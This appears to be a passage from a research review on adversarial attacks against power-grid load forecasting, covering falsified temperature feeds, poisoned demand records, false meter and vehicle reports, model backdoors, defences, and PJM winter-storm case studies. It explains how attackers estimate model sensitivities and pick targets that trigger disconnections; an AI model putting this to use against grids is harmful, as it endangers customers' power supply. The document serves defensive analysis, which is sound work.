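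This supports the calmer view only up to a point. Huang and colleagues count controlled disconnections as a success because they prevent something worse, but Chen and colleagues count them as harm. The protections also respond to sudden changes, whereas a false day-ahead forecast may leave slow-starting plants off when the operator needs them. Cardenas himself later wrote a reply with Shekari and Beyah, *MaDIoT 2.0*, which argues that attackers with extra knowledge of the grid can mount more sophisticated attacks.

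ERCOT and its independent market monitor also disagree about how much protection operators need against ordinary errors. ERCOT (2025) planned to set its 2026 reserves using modelled plant failures and errors in net load forecasts made 30 minutes and six hours ahead. The monitor objected to the six-hour figure. Camron Berati of Potomac Economics told S&P Global that one hour would be enough, because a significant amount of unscheduled capacity can typically come online in that time. In written comments, the monitor said that under the proposal ERCOT would buy 133% more reserve than the reliability standard required, and that the last 3 GW would add no reliability (IMM, 2025).

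If the monitor is right, Texas has a large margin against many forecasting errors, including deliberate ones. But an attack may not follow the pattern of ordinary errors, because an attacker can choose the hour and the direction. Suppose a system's ordinary errors follow a bell curve centred on zero, with a standard deviation of 400 MW, and its operator holds 800 MW of reserve. Net load then exceeds the forecast by more than the reserve about 2% of the time. If an attacker lowers the forecast by 600 MW, an ordinary error of 200 MW in the same direction uses up the rest of the reserve, and the chance of a shortfall rises to about 31%. Someone who trusts the safeguards would reply that the risk rises this much only if later forecasts fail to correct the 600 MW error and the operators fail to notice it.

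The safeguards themselves depend on forecast data. In July 2026, ERCOT disclosed in *Discrepancy from 2026 Ancillary Services Methodology* that it had been buying less reserve than its approved method appeared to require. One cause was that its model mishandled records of past forecast errors and so underestimated the uncertainty in net load. The error was accidental, but deliberately corrupted records could have the same effect.

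Operators' corrections also cost money. CAISO's *Market performance and planning forum* (2026) reported that better market processes had reduced its use of load adjustments and lowered costs. This is sensible, but operators who make fewer adjustments may have fewer chances to correct a false forecast.

### Finding and repairing corrupted data

Supporters of detection want to stop false data before it reaches the forecast. Zhou, Canady and colleagues (2020), in *Overcoming Stealthy Adversarial Attacks on Power Grid Load Predictions*, argue for checking data from smart meters, which record customers' electricity use. Genuine readings tend to follow regular patterns, so a model that has learned those patterns can flag readings that don't fit and replace them with estimates.

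Load forecasting gives the defender another advantage, because the utility learns the actual demand soon after each forecast and can use the result to decide how strictly to screen the next set of readings. Image recognition systems, on which researchers have tested many attacks, often get no such feedback. Zhou and colleagues also stress that their method works with other defences and with an existing forecasting model, so a utility wouldn't have to replace its model.

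Detection can limit an attack even if it never catches the attacker. If a utility rejects any temperature more than 2 °F from a second supplier's figure, an attacker who controls one feed has to stay within that limit. If the second feed is accurate and the forecast changes by 50 MW per degree, the attacker can shift the forecast by at most 100 MW.

The same approach applies to historical data. *A Self-scaled Approximate ℓ₀ Regularization Robust Model for Outlier Detection* (2025) proposes a way to find unusual values and applies it to load records that an attacker has raised or lowered. Its example uses a regression model, so this type of data poisoning can also affect models other than neural networks. A utility can take days or weeks to check its training records, but it may have only minutes to check a new reading.

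Detectors can mistake rare events for false data. If one replaces the temperatures from a record freeze with more normal ones, it lowers the load forecast on the day when demand is highest. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that sensitive settings cause harmful false alarms and that the best protection can require a lot of computing.

### Tolerating what detection misses

In *Enabling Cyberattack-Resilient Load Forecasting through Adversarial Machine Learning*, Tang, Jiao and colleagues (2020) call anomaly detection an important step but argue that some false data will get past it and that false alarms will also affect the forecast. They therefore want the model itself to be less sensitive to malicious inputs. Older robust methods give less weight to extreme values, which helps against crude tampering but may not work against an attacker who keeps every value plausible.

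Tang and colleagues propose adversarial training, in which the defender creates corrupted examples and trains the model on them along with clean data. The model then learns to forecast reasonably well from either. They present this as a trade-off, because a model that is more robust under attack may be less accurate on normal days.

Critics of adversarial training point out that it prepares a model only for attacks like those in its training. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), a review, notes that it lacks formal guarantees. The alternative is a certified bound, a proved limit on how far the output can move for any input change within a stated budget. One way to get such a bound is to design a model that satisfies

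|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ K · ‖x − x′‖

for every pair of inputs x and x′. The number K is called the Lipschitz constant. If x and x′ differ only in their temperatures, by at most 4 °F, and K is 50 MW per degree, their forecasts can differ by at most 200 MW. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, argue that a decade of progress has narrowed the gap between networks with such guarantees and those that merely perform well in tests. The guarantee is also cheap to calculate, since it takes only one run of the model.

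A bound could also help operators schedule reserve. An operator who knows that tampering within the budget can lower the forecast by no more than 200 MW could hold another 200 MW of reserve. Operators already size reserve using past forecast errors, and this would add an allowance for the worst case. The extra reserve would cost money, and anyone who already thinks that operators buy too much would want good evidence that the threat is real.

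Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) warn in *Position* that certified models may provide "more security theater than actual security". They write mainly about classifiers, which sort inputs into categories. A certificate guarantees that a small change to an input won't alter its category, but if an attacker has already altered the input, the certificate may apply to a wrong answer. Users who misunderstand this might see no need for other security measures.

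The objection is weaker for a numerical forecast. If the temperatures received are within 4 °F of the true ones, the forecast is within 200 MW of what the true ones would have produced, and the operator doesn't need to know whether an attack took place. But the 200 MW limit no longer holds if an attacker can change the temperatures by 10 °F, and the forecast could be inaccurate even with the true temperatures. A low K can also make the model respond too little to real weather. If demand rises by 50 MW per degree but the model can add only 30 MW, a 10-degree rise leaves the forecast 200 MW too low even without an attack.

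### Which views are compatible

Detection and tolerance work well together, as most of their supporters acknowledge. Chen and colleagues recommend both anomaly detection and robust statistics. A detector can limit how much an attacker can change the data unnoticed, and a certified bound can translate that limit into the largest resulting change in the forecast, in megawatts. A utility choosing between them mainly has to decide where to spend money first and which errors it is more willing to accept on ordinary days.

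A person can also consistently believe that forecasts are easy to manipulate and that the grid would usually withstand the manipulation. Chen and colleagues assume that the attacker acts only at the day-ahead stage, and their model has no later step in which the operator can start more plants. The case for ordinary safeguards depends largely on such later steps. The two views conflict only if one side claims that manipulation would often cause serious harm, or the other claims that existing safeguards make extra protection unnecessary.

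Five questions would help to settle the remaining disagreements:

- Can an attacker steer a load forecast in a chosen direction with changes small enough to seem plausible? If not, the concern about outside weather data loses much of its force.
- Does the error survive into dispatch? The case for relying on ordinary safeguards needs later forecasts to be independent of the false data, and enough plants to be able to start in time.
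- Do markets amplify it? *Does Demand Response Increase Vulnerability to Cyber Attacks by Adversarial Data Modifications?* (2026) examines factories that schedule their work around price forecasts. If many companies follow the same false forecast, real demand could change as well as the operator's plan.
- Do learned optimisers, which predict the answer to a dispatch problem instead of solving it, remove a check? A conventional optimiser can't tell that a forecast is false, but its solution has to respect the limits it has for each plant and line. A learned one may not.
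- Can operators rely on detection, or on limits to a forecast's sensitivity, against an attacker who knows about the defence? If either fails, they need to know how much protection the other still provides, and what it costs on days without an attack.

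## Can an attacker steer a load forecast?

Researchers have shown that small changes to temperature data can move a load forecast by hundreds of megawatts in a direction they choose. But they did this with forecasting models they had built themselves, and they gave the simulated attacker access that a real one might struggle to get. An attacker could try to influence a forecast through:

- the weather data that the model reads each day
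- the records of past demand from which the model learns
- live reports from meters, batteries or vehicles
- the model itself.

The most detailed evidence concerns weather data.

### The worst case for a small change

A model f turns a list of inputs x into a forecast in megawatts. An attacker adds a change δᵢ to each input xᵢ. If no change can be larger than the perturbation budget ε, the worst case is

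Δ(ε) = max over δ: |f(x + δ) − f(x)|, with |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every i

For a large neural network this is hard to calculate exactly, but sensitivities give a good estimate when ε is small. The sensitivity sᵢ is how far the forecast moves per unit change in input i while the other inputs stay the same. To a first approximation, the effects add up:

f(x + δ) − f(x) ≈ s₁δ₁ + s₂δ₂ + … + sₙδₙ

Each term is largest when δᵢ has the full size ε and the same sign as sᵢ, which makes the term ε·|sᵢ|. The attacker can do this for every input at once, so

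Δ(ε) ≈ ε · (|s₁| + |s₂| + … + |sₙ|)

Reversing all the signs lowers the forecast by the same amount.

Suppose a forecast for tomorrow evening uses 24 hourly temperatures. Each 1 °F increase in any of sixteen of them raises the forecast by 15 MW. Each 1 °F increase in any of the other eight, which are from early in the day, lowers it by 15 MW, because the model has learned that demand is higher when the temperature climbs steeply. If all 24 temperatures are 1 °F too high, the forecast rises by 16 × 15 − 8 × 15 = 120 MW. If an attacker raises the sixteen by 1 °F and lowers the eight by 1 °F, the forecast rises by 24 × 15 = 360 MW, even though each temperature is still off by only 1 °F.

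Ordinary errors rarely all push the forecast in the same direction, as the attacker's do. If each temperature were 1 °F too high or too low at random, the forecast error would have a standard deviation of 15 × √24, or about 73 MW. The chance that all 24 errors would push the forecast up is about one in 17 million. Real weather errors tend to run in the same direction for hours, which makes them more like the uniform error than the attacker's pattern.

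The formula also shows why extra inputs can increase the risk. A model that reads 24 hourly temperatures from each of five cities has 120 temperature inputs. Even if their average absolute sensitivity is only 3 MW per °F, a patterned 1 °F change to all of them would again move the forecast by 360 MW.

An attacker may not need to change every input. *Cyber Resilience Assessment of Unbalanced Distribution System Restoration* describes a method that finds the few weather values that affect the forecast most and changes only those. If four of the 24 temperatures had sensitivities of 45 MW per °F and the other twenty had sensitivities of 9 MW per °F, changing only the four would produce half of the worst case.

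The estimate becomes less reliable as ε grows, because the sensitivities change with the inputs. Attack methods therefore usually take small steps and recalculate the sensitivities after each one.

### Altered temperatures in the Swiss experiment

Chen and colleagues tested this kind of attack on Switzerland's national demand, which normally lies between 6,500 and 9,500 MW. They collected hourly demand data for January 2015 to May 2017 from a public European database, and day-ahead weather forecasts for cities such as Zurich, Basel and Lucerne from an online service. They trained a recurrent neural network, which reads the hours in sequence, to forecast demand a day ahead. On unaltered test data, its forecasts had a MAPE of 1.58%.

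The simulated attacker could change only the temperatures. Over 300 hours of test data, the attack tried to raise the load forecast in the first half and lower it in the second, and the forecast moved in the intended direction both times. Temperature changes of up to 1 °F shifted the forecast by more than 500 MW in some hours, and changes of up to 5 °F caused errors of more than 1,200 MW. These are the larger errors in the period, not averages, but 500 MW is 5 to 8% of Swiss demand, and a day-ahead temperature forecast is often wrong by a degree.

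A real change of one degree would probably affect Swiss demand much less. The forecast moves so much because the attack adds up many small sensitivities. Increasing the budget fivefold seems to have only doubled or tripled the shift, which suggests the simple formula would overstate the effect of larger changes on this model.

The attacker in these tests did not know the model's coefficients but could query the model, which means submitting inputs and seeing the resulting forecasts. Two queries are enough to estimate one sensitivity:

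sᵢ ≈ [f(x with xᵢ raised by h) − f(x with xᵢ lowered by h)] / 2h

If raising one temperature by 1 °F gives a forecast of 8,015 MW and lowering it by 1 °F gives 7,985 MW, the sensitivity is 15 MW per °F. Estimating all 24 sensitivities in the earlier example would take 48 queries for each step of the attack. Chen and colleagues found that attacks using such estimates worked nearly as well as attacks using full knowledge of the model. Keeping the coefficients secret therefore gives little protection if outsiders can send unlimited queries.

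*Exploiting Vulnerabilities of Load Forecasting Through Adversarial Attacks* also tests an attacker who can't query the model. This attacker trains a substitute model on past demand and weather, finds temperatures that mislead the substitute, and feeds them to the real model. The table gives the MAPE for three types of neural network, with a budget of 4 °F for both attacks.

| Model | Unaltered data | Attack using a substitute | Attack using queries |
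|---|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward network | 1.68% | 12.72% | 13.09% |
| Recurrent network | 1.58% | 9.82% | 11.68% |
| LSTM | 1.51% | 9.04% | 11.87% |

On a load of 8,000 MW, an error of 11.68% is about 930 MW. Accuracy on unaltered data is a poor guide to how well each network resists an attack. The LSTM was the most accurate, but the query attack harmed its forecasts slightly more than the recurrent network's. Attempts to lower the forecast usually caused larger percentage errors than attempts to raise it.

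The substitute had an unrealistic advantage because it learned from the same data as the real model. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that less or different data could weaken the attack. The attacker also knew which type of neural network the forecaster used.

Another simplification is to ignore geography. *FABLE* (2025), a study of attacks on AI weather models, notes that earlier attacks on energy forecasts changed weather inputs over time but did not account for how weather varies from place to place. An attack that raises the input temperature for Zurich and lowers it for Basel in the same hour may keep both within a degree of the truth and still create an unrealistic weather map. Requiring neighbouring temperatures to be consistent would rule out some of the most effective attacks, so the attacker would achieve less than the formula predicts.

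### Manipulating the weather forecast itself

An attacker could try to make a weather model produce wrong temperatures instead of altering the temperatures on their way to a utility. *Adversarial Observations in Weather Forecasting* (Imgrund, Eisenhofer and Rieck, 2025) tested this on GenCast, an AI weather model from Google. Santee Cooper is adopting a different model, so the results may not carry over.

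GenCast starts from an estimate of the current atmosphere on a global grid. Forecasting centres produce this estimate by combining observations from satellites, weather stations and other sources with a recent short-range forecast. Imgrund and colleagues simulated an attacker who adds small errors to the estimate, sized to represent control of one weather satellite out of about a hundred. The attacker tried to make GenCast falsely forecast extreme weather two days ahead at 100 sites, chosen at random from the world's 1,000 most populous urban centres.

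At the largest budget, the attack could raise the forecast temperature by 24.6 °C (44 °F). The paper's abstract describes the attack as changing less than 0.1% of the measurements. In the experiment, the percentage is the size of the added errors relative to the normal error in the grid, not the share of measurements changed. The attacker can make these tiny changes all over the world.

A much smaller change, such as 5 °F, could mislead a grid operator and would look far less suspicious than a false heat wave. But this type of attack gives less control over the pattern of hourly temperatures that a load model uses. In the earlier example, making all 24 temperatures 5 °F too high would raise the load forecast by 600 MW, while the most effective pattern within the same limit would raise it by 1,800 MW.

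Other users of the weather forecast might also notice the manipulation. When Imgrund and colleagues used the attack to hide the European heat wave of 2006, the false forecast also removed extreme temperatures outside the target area. It showed only 5 to 10 °C around the North Sea, which would look absurd in a heat wave. They point out that an attacker could avoid this by aiming for a particular temperature instead of the lowest possible one, but even a believable change would reach everyone who uses that forecast.

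The attack also requires complete knowledge of the weather model. That is plausible for the many leading AI weather models that have been published, but much less so for a private one. At one forecast every 12 hours, querying an operational weather model 1,000 times would take about 500 days.

A real attacker would have two further problems. Forecasting centres blend a satellite's data with many other observations, so controlling that data would not give the attacker control of the grid. The attacker would also have to keep the deception going as new forecasts replaced the old ones. Imgrund and colleagues respond that they deliberately kept their budget small to allow for the blending, and that spreading the changes over several forecasts might make them harder to notice. They didn't test either claim on a complete forecasting system.

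*Forecasting Fails* (2025) also steers an AI weather model by changing its starting conditions. In one test, the attack moved a 24-hour forecast closer to the weather expected 120 hours ahead than to the weather that actually followed. The test put no limit on the size of the changes, so it doesn't show that an attacker could steer the model without being noticed.

### Poisoned records of past demand

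Data poisoning takes longer to work than altering today's temperature data, because the false records have no effect until someone trains the model on them. The damage then lasts until someone corrects the records and retrains the model.

The worst-case formula applies here too. A linear regression's forecast is a weighted sum of the past loads in its training data:

ŷ = h₁L₁ + h₂L₂ + … + hₙLₙ

The weights h depend on how the weather and calendar for the forecast hour compare with those in the records. If an attacker can change each past load by at most ε megawatts, the forecast can move by at most ε · (|h₁| + |h₂| + … + |hₙ|). This bound is exact for a regression, provided the attacker changes only the loads.

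Suppose a utility's records show an average demand of 4,000 MW on 80 °F days and 4,500 MW on 90 °F days. A straight line through these points gives a forecast of 5,000 MW for a 100 °F day. If an attacker lowers the 80 °F loads by 100 MW and raises the 90 °F loads by 100 MW, the forecast for 100 °F rises to 5,300 MW, an error three times the size of the change to any record. The forecast for 85 °F is still 4,250 MW, so staff who checked the model on an 85 °F day would find nothing wrong. The largest error would come on a day hotter than any in the records.

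Luo, Hong and Fang (2018), in *Benchmarking robustness of load forecasting models under data integrity attacks*, measured how accurately four types of model forecast load when given corrupted load records. They took public data from a 2012 forecasting competition and multiplied past loads by random factors. Each model then forecast a full year using the actual weather, so that weather forecast errors wouldn't affect the comparison.

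Support vector regression was the most robust, closely followed by multiple linear regression. A neural network did worse than both, and fuzzy interaction regression, which allows conditions such as "hot" to apply by degrees, did worst. All four gave unsatisfactory forecasts when the corruption was large. This is further evidence that newer or more flexible models don't necessarily resist bad data better than a plain regression. But the corruption was random, so the benchmark only shows how much damage careless tampering can do. A planned attack could do more damage with smaller changes.

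In *Poisoning Attack on Load Forecasting*, Liang, He and Chen (2019) developed a planned attack using data from the same competition. They derived a formula that quickly estimates how a regression will change after each round of poisoning, without retraining it. A search algorithm uses the formula to choose which changes to make. They then used the regression's solution to guide attacks on other models, including neural networks. They report that the attack works even when the forecaster screens the data for outliers. To make these calculations, an attacker would need the training records or a close copy, and to carry out the attack, a way to change the originals.

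### False reports from meters and vehicles

Some forecasts also use live data from customers' equipment. *Evaluating Resilience of Grid Load Predictions under Stealthy Adversarial Attacks* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2020) simulated a local network in which an attacker controls some of the smart meters. False readings from these meters alone affected the demand predictions. This was a worst-case test, because the attacker had full knowledge of both the prediction model and the system that checked for unusual data.

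An attacker may also benefit from choosing when to act. *INTARG* (Kirman Tokgoz, Gungor and colleagues, 2026) studies attacks on minute-by-minute electricity data from individual homes, including 25 houses in the Austin area of Texas. The attacker knows the forecasting model, sees only recent data, and can alter new readings as they arrive. The attacker changes fewer than 10% of the readings, concentrating on moments when the expected damage is greatest, many of them during peak use.

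The headline result is that the new attack caused up to 2.42 times the error of an older attack, not of normal forecasts. For the Texas houses, the error was about 0.24 under the new attack and 0.10 under the older one, on a scale where 1 is the full range of the data. Kirman Tokgoz and colleagues measured the error only at the moments under attack.

The way Kirman Tokgoz and colleagues chose when to attack may exaggerate the benefit. Their attack acts when the model's prediction interval, the range it predicts for demand, is unusually wide. A wide interval normally means the model is uncertain, but they treat it as a sign of confidence. The attack may therefore occur at moments that are already hard to forecast, in which case some of the extra error would have occurred without tampering.

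The results are also on a much smaller scale than a system-wide load forecast. If an attacker could change each home's reading by 0.5 kW, and the changes added up, moving the total by 100 MW would take 200,000 homes. Altering one temperature feed could have the same effect with far fewer changes.

An attacker could similarly deceive the operator of a vehicle-to-grid system, which lets parked electric cars return power to the grid. The operator needs to estimate how much help the cars can give. A car charging at 7 kW can provide 14 kW by stopping and sending 7 kW back, while an idle car can provide only 7 kW. If 1,000 idle cars falsely report that they are charging at 7 kW, the operator overestimates the available help by 7 MW.

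*Deceiving Flexibility* (Gun, Wang and Jafarigiv, 2026) simulated 10,000 cars, 30% of which sent false reports of their battery charge and power use. The attacker could alter these reports but couldn't control the charging. The attacker also simulated the affected cars to keep the false reports consistent with how real batteries behave and with the predictions of the operator's model.

When the operator asked for 50 MW, the cars delivered only 25.95 MW, although they could have supplied 68.2 MW. The operator sends one instruction to all cars, and each car responds according to its charge level and whether it is charging. The false reports had misled the operator about these conditions, so many of the cars it expected to respond did not.

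Gun and colleagues also report that the average percentage error in the power delivered rose from 5.49% to 520.28%. That figure is harder to interpret because percentage errors become very large when the requested amount is small. If the operator asks for 1 MW and the delivered power is off by 5 MW, the error is 500%.

This experiment manipulated an estimate of flexibility, not a load forecast. But false reports could also affect forecasts of battery charge, such as ERCOT's, if nobody checked the reports against metered power.

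### Changing the model

An attacker who can alter the model's coefficients doesn't need carefully chosen inputs. Cutting every forecast by 5% would lower an 8,000 MW forecast by 400 MW, though staff would soon notice a constant error. A change that took effect only above 95 °F could go unnoticed until the next heat wave. An attacker can get a similar result by poisoning the training data to create a backdoor, the hidden trigger described in *Mind the Intention*.

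Chen and colleagues do not test direct tampering because they assume that operators keep their trained models safe. That assumption is reasonable for a model inside a well-protected control centre, but less certain for one that an outside company hosts or updates, since the operator then also depends on that company's security.

### How realistic is the access?

The main uncertainty about query attacks is whether an outsider can submit inputs to the model a grid operator uses. Chen and colleagues suggest that commercial forecasting services might make this possible, and *Cyber Resilience Assessment of Unbalanced Distribution System Restoration* makes a similar argument about cloud-based models. Neither shows that an operator's own model is open to such queries. A customer who can query a company's general forecasting service may not be able to query the version trained for a particular utility.

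An attack using a substitute model may be more practical, because it needs no queries. Chen and colleagues obtained their Swiss demand data from a public source, and an attacker could do the same. An attacker could also compare ERCOT's published forecasts with the weather to learn roughly how each of its load models behaves, but wouldn't know the operator's exact inputs.

Averaging several temperature feeds also weakens an attack. If a utility averages two feeds and an attacker controls one, a 1 °F change becomes 0.5 °F, and the 360 MW shift in the earlier example falls to 180 MW. Buying from two suppliers helps less if both rely on the same weather model. Using several load models can also weaken an attack, but the substitute experiment shows that temperatures chosen to distort one model's forecast can also distort the forecast of another model trained on similar data.

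Some of the experiments by Chen and colleagues also assume that the operator forecasts demand separately at each point on the network, and that an attacker can alter the temperature data for only some of those points. This lets the attacker concentrate errors near a weak power line. If an operator instead forecasts total demand and divides it among locations in fixed proportions, false temperatures would change all the local forecasts by the same percentage. An attacker could still make the total too low but couldn't choose where the error fell.

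All of these results come from simulations, so they can't show whether anyone has ever attacked a working grid operator's forecast.

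## Does a wrong load forecast lead to harmful dispatch?

A load forecast that is too low can leave customers without power, but only if the error is larger than the operator's spare capacity and nobody corrects it in time to start another plant. A forecast that is too high mostly wastes money. In simulations by Chen and colleagues, falsified temperatures led to disconnections on most days, but the simulations left out what operators do after setting the day-ahead schedule. PJM's load forecasts were several per cent wrong in two recent winter storms, yet it did not have to order disconnections in either, which suggests that these later actions make a large difference.

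### A three-plant example

Suppose true demand at 18:00 tomorrow is 1,000 MW, and the operator adds a 3% reserve to its forecast. It has three plants:

- A can produce 600 MW at $20 per megawatt-hour.
- B can produce 300 MW at $35.
- C can produce 200 MW at $50, but takes many hours to start.

With a correct forecast, the operator needs 1,030 MW of capacity. Plants A and B have only 900 MW between them, so the operator switches on all three plants. At 18:00, A produces 600 MW, B 300 MW and C 100 MW, at a cost of $27,500 an hour.

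If an attacker lowers the forecast to 870 MW, the requirement falls to 896 MW. A and B can cover that, so the operator leaves C off. When 1,000 MW of demand arrives, A and B are 100 MW short even at full output. The outcome then depends on whether the operator has another plant that can start quickly.

| Forecast | Plants running at 18:00 | Result | Generation cost per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 MW | A, B and C | All demand met | $27,500 |
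| 870 MW | A and B | 100 MW of customers disconnected | $22,500 |
| 870 MW | A, B and a fast-starting plant at $200 | All demand met | $42,500 |

The fast-starting plant prevents a shortage at an extra cost of $15,000 an hour. The middle row has the lowest generation cost only because it excludes the cost of the disconnection to customers.

An error of the same size in the other direction does much less harm. Suppose true demand is 850 MW, which A and B can supply for $20,750 an hour, and the forecast is 130 MW too high, at 980 MW. The operator switches on C unnecessarily. If C can't run below 80 MW, it displaces 80 MW of cheaper output from B, and the cost rises to $21,950 an hour. The error wastes $1,200 an hour plus the cost of starting C, but nobody loses power.

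A simple bound relates the size of the error to the size of the shortage. If F is the forecast, L is actual demand and r is the reserve as a share of the forecast, the operator switches on at least (1 + r) · F of capacity. So, if every plant works,

shortage ≤ L − (1 + r) · F

With a 3% reserve, a shortage is possible only if the forecast is more than 2.9% below actual demand. It may take a larger error, because each plant adds a large block of capacity. In the example, the operator switches on C whenever the forecast is above about 874 MW. A forecast of 880 MW is 12% too low but has no effect, because C still runs. At 870 MW, the operator leaves C off and the system is 100 MW short. An attacker who knows the list of plants and the reserve rule can work out which forecast to aim for, while one who doesn't may cause a large forecast error that has no effect.

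The example omits power lines, start-up costs and plant failures, which would make some outcomes worse. It also omits imports, customers who have agreed to cut their use, and later forecasts that might lead the operator to start C after all, each of which would reduce the shortage. The fast-starting plant responds instantly in the example, but a real one would take some minutes, and reserves would have to fill the gap until then.

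### When the total is right but the location is wrong

An operator can have enough total capacity and still be unable to deliver it. Suppose a line that can carry 300 MW connects a western area and an eastern area. The western plants are cheap and have plenty of capacity. The east has one slow-starting plant.

The forecast is 700 MW in the west and 300 MW in the east. The line can carry just enough power to supply the east, so the operator leaves the eastern plant off. Actual demand is 600 MW in the west and 400 MW in the east. The total is still 1,000 MW and the western plants can produce all of it, but 400 MW would have to flow over a 300 MW line. The operator must disconnect 100 MW of demand in the east or let the line run above its limit, which risks damaging it or tripping its protective equipment.

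Reserve can't make up for a forecast error in one area if the transmission line between them has no spare capacity. Operators therefore often hold some reserve in particular areas and check in advance what would happen if a line or plant failed. An attacker can exploit poorly located reserve only if the operator forecasts each area's load separately.

### Disconnections on the test networks

Chen and colleagues fed their falsified forecasts into the unit commitment and economic dispatch problems, using two standard test networks with 14 and 118 buses. A bus is a point where plants, customers and power lines connect. The 14-bus network had 15,500 MW of generating capacity, more than one and a half times the year's peak demand. For each of 122 days of Swiss demand, the software used the false forecast to select which plants to switch on, then dispatched only those plants against actual demand.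 With unaltered forecasts, it never had to disconnect any customers.

An attacker who knows the network can choose targets by trial. In Chen and colleagues' method, the attacker solves the operator's commitment problem and looks for plants near maximum or zero output and lines near their limits. The attacker picks a location near one of these, calculates the highest and lowest forecasts that false temperatures could produce there, and keeps whichever is more likely to change the schedule. If the schedule stays the same, the attacker adds another location. The attacker is in effect searching for thresholds like the 874 MW one in the three-plant example.

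When the attacker knew the network and changed temperature forecasts by up to 5 °F, the attack led to disconnections on more than 100 of the 122 days. Altering the forecast at a single location was enough on more than 40 days. When the attacker didn't know the network and chose locations at random, the same number of altered forecasts caused disconnections on fewer days, but the system was still vulnerable.

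Too little capacity was only one cause. In other cases, a line reached its limit or the running plants couldn't increase their output fast enough. If demand rises by 900 MW in an hour and the running plants can add only 700 MW, the operator is 200 MW short even if those plants have capacity to spare. An attacker can cause this by flattening the peak in the forecast so the software doesn't prepare for a steep rise.

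The test on the 118-bus network covered a single day. The attacker knew the network and altered the forecasts at five locations, then at ten. The resulting schedules left several generators off. In real time, some lines exceeded their limits, other generators ran at full capacity and some customers lost power. One of the places that lost power had its own generator, which the false schedule had left off. The test shows how errors at a few locations can spread through a larger network, but one day is not enough to estimate how often this would happen.

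The 14-bus results count days with any disconnection, so a day with 5 MW disconnected for an hour counts the same as one with 500 MW disconnected all evening. The count also treats each day separately, whereas a real operator would look for the cause after the first unexplained shortage and would probably not keep using the same temperature data for another hundred days.

### Which way the assumptions bias the results

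The 3% reserve probably makes the attack look more harmful than it would be. Chen and colleagues took it from a review of reserve practices, and it covers only capacity that plants already running can supply at short notice. Operators often have much more available, especially in bad weather. For 23 December 2022, at the start of Winter Storm Elliott, PJM expected a load of 126,968 MW and called more than 155,750 MW into operation, a margin of 23%, according to its *Winter Storm Elliott Overview* (2023). *Winter Storm Fern* (Romero Luna, 2026), a presentation by PJM's market monitor, reports that during that storm in January 2026 PJM carried an average of 9,981 MW of reserve that could respond within 30 minutes, or about 8% of load.

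The bound from the three-plant example shows how much the margin matters. If actual demand is 8,000 MW and an attack lowers the forecast by 11.68%, the false forecast is about 7,066 MW. Chen and colleagues reported 11.68% as the average error for one model with temperature changes of up to 4 °F.

| Capacity switched on, relative to the forecast | Capacity available | Largest possible shortage |
|---|---|---|
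| 3% above | 7,278 MW | 722 MW |
| 8% above | 7,631 MW | 369 MW |
| 23% above | 8,691 MW | None |

On an ordinary day, an operator might have a margin close to the top row. PJM's *System Operations Report* (2026) gives an average hourly forecast error of 1.73% for January 2026, so a 3% margin would cover most normal errors. An attacker would therefore do better to choose an ordinary day than a stormy one.

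Ruling out any change after the day-ahead stage exaggerates the harm even more. The 14-bus network had more than 5,000 MW of capacity beyond the year's highest demand, so on every day with a generation shortage, the operator had idle plants it wasn't allowed to start. In reality, only some of these plants would be too slow to help. In the three-plant example, a corrected forecast that arrives while C still has time to start brings the cost back to $27,500 an hour. The network also used Swiss demand data without Swiss plants. Switzerland gets most of its electricity from hydropower, which is usually quick to start.

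The simulated operator has no second forecast and no staff to question the first. PJM has both, so this omission also overstates the harm in most cases. But a second forecast gives little protection if it uses the same false temperatures, and staff can also make a correct forecast worse. Chen and colleagues left out these checks to see what the false forecast alone could do. Their result is closer to an upper estimate for the error they studied than to a prediction for a working grid.

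The simulation leaves out plant breakdowns, which has the opposite effect. All the spare capacity is available to cover the forecast error, whereas on a real day some of it may already be covering breakdowns.

### Winter Storm Elliott, when the forecast was too low

On 23 December 2022, temperatures in PJM's region fell by 29 °F in 12 hours, the sharpest drop in a decade, according to PJM analysis reported in Energy Connects' *Biggest US Grid Had 23% Power-Plant Failure in December Storm*. PJM's load forecast for the day was about 8,000 MW too low, according to the consultancy ScottMadden's *Winter Storm Elliott*. The error was about 6% of the implied load.

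This error would not have caused a shortage if PJM's plants had worked. PJM had called on 155,750 MW, which was over 20,000 MW more than the actual load. With a 23% margin, a shortage is possible under the bound only when the forecast is more than about 18% too low.

Plant failures used up much of that margin. By the morning peak on 24 December, PJM was missing about 57,000 MW of generation, according to its *Winter Storm Elliott FAQ* (2023). PJM's forecast for that peak, from 5:45 the previous morning, was also too low. It was 119,745 MW, an error of 8.62%, or roughly 11,000 MW, according to a presentation by the economist Paul Sotkiewicz. The missing generation was about five times as large as the forecast error.

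PJM used several measures to close the gap:

- It called on customers who had agreed to cut their use in an emergency. These cuts began to take effect at 18:00 on 23 December, according to a PJM timeline presented by Fitzpatrick (2023), which also shows that all of PJM's exports to its neighbours were flowing again by 22:00.
- It drew on reserves. PJM's *System Operations Report* (2023) counts five events in December 2022 in which PJM used reserve from running plants, and eight in which it used reserve shared with other operators.
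- It appealed to the public to use less electricity.
- It obtained an emergency order from the US Department of Energy on the afternoon of 24 December, after some plants had said they would shut down at 18:00 because of limits on their emissions.

PJM's operators avoided interruptions and at times helped neighbouring grids, according to the American Public Power Association's summary of PJM's report on the storm. Duke Energy Carolinas did disconnect some customers in rotation on 24 December. ScottMadden puts Duke's forecast error at around 10%, but Duke had also lost generation.

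Elliott therefore partly supports both sides. Forecast errors of 6 to 9% did not cause disconnections in PJM, even with an extraordinary number of plants out of service. But the errors added to the emergency, and an attacker who could lower a forecast during a storm would need to cause only part of the shortage.

After the storm, S&P Global quoted an expert, Silverstein, who called MAPE inappropriate for judging load forecasts because "what matters is not the mean but the misses". In its *Winter Storm Elliott Report Stakeholder Session* (2023), PJM later recommended improving its load forecasts for extreme weather and examining when it should hold more reserve. It also proposed studying scheduling plants several days ahead so that they could secure fuel.

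### Winter Storm Fern, when the forecast was too high

In January 2026, an early PJM forecast was wrong in the other direction. Gas suppliers were selling fuel for the weekend of 24 January as a package that ran until Tuesday morning, so PJM had to decide by 9:00 on Friday 23 January which gas plants it would need up to 10:00 on 27 January. According to PJM's *January Cold Weather Operations* (2026), its forecast peak for 8:00 on that Tuesday was 147,347 MW, which would have been a winter record.

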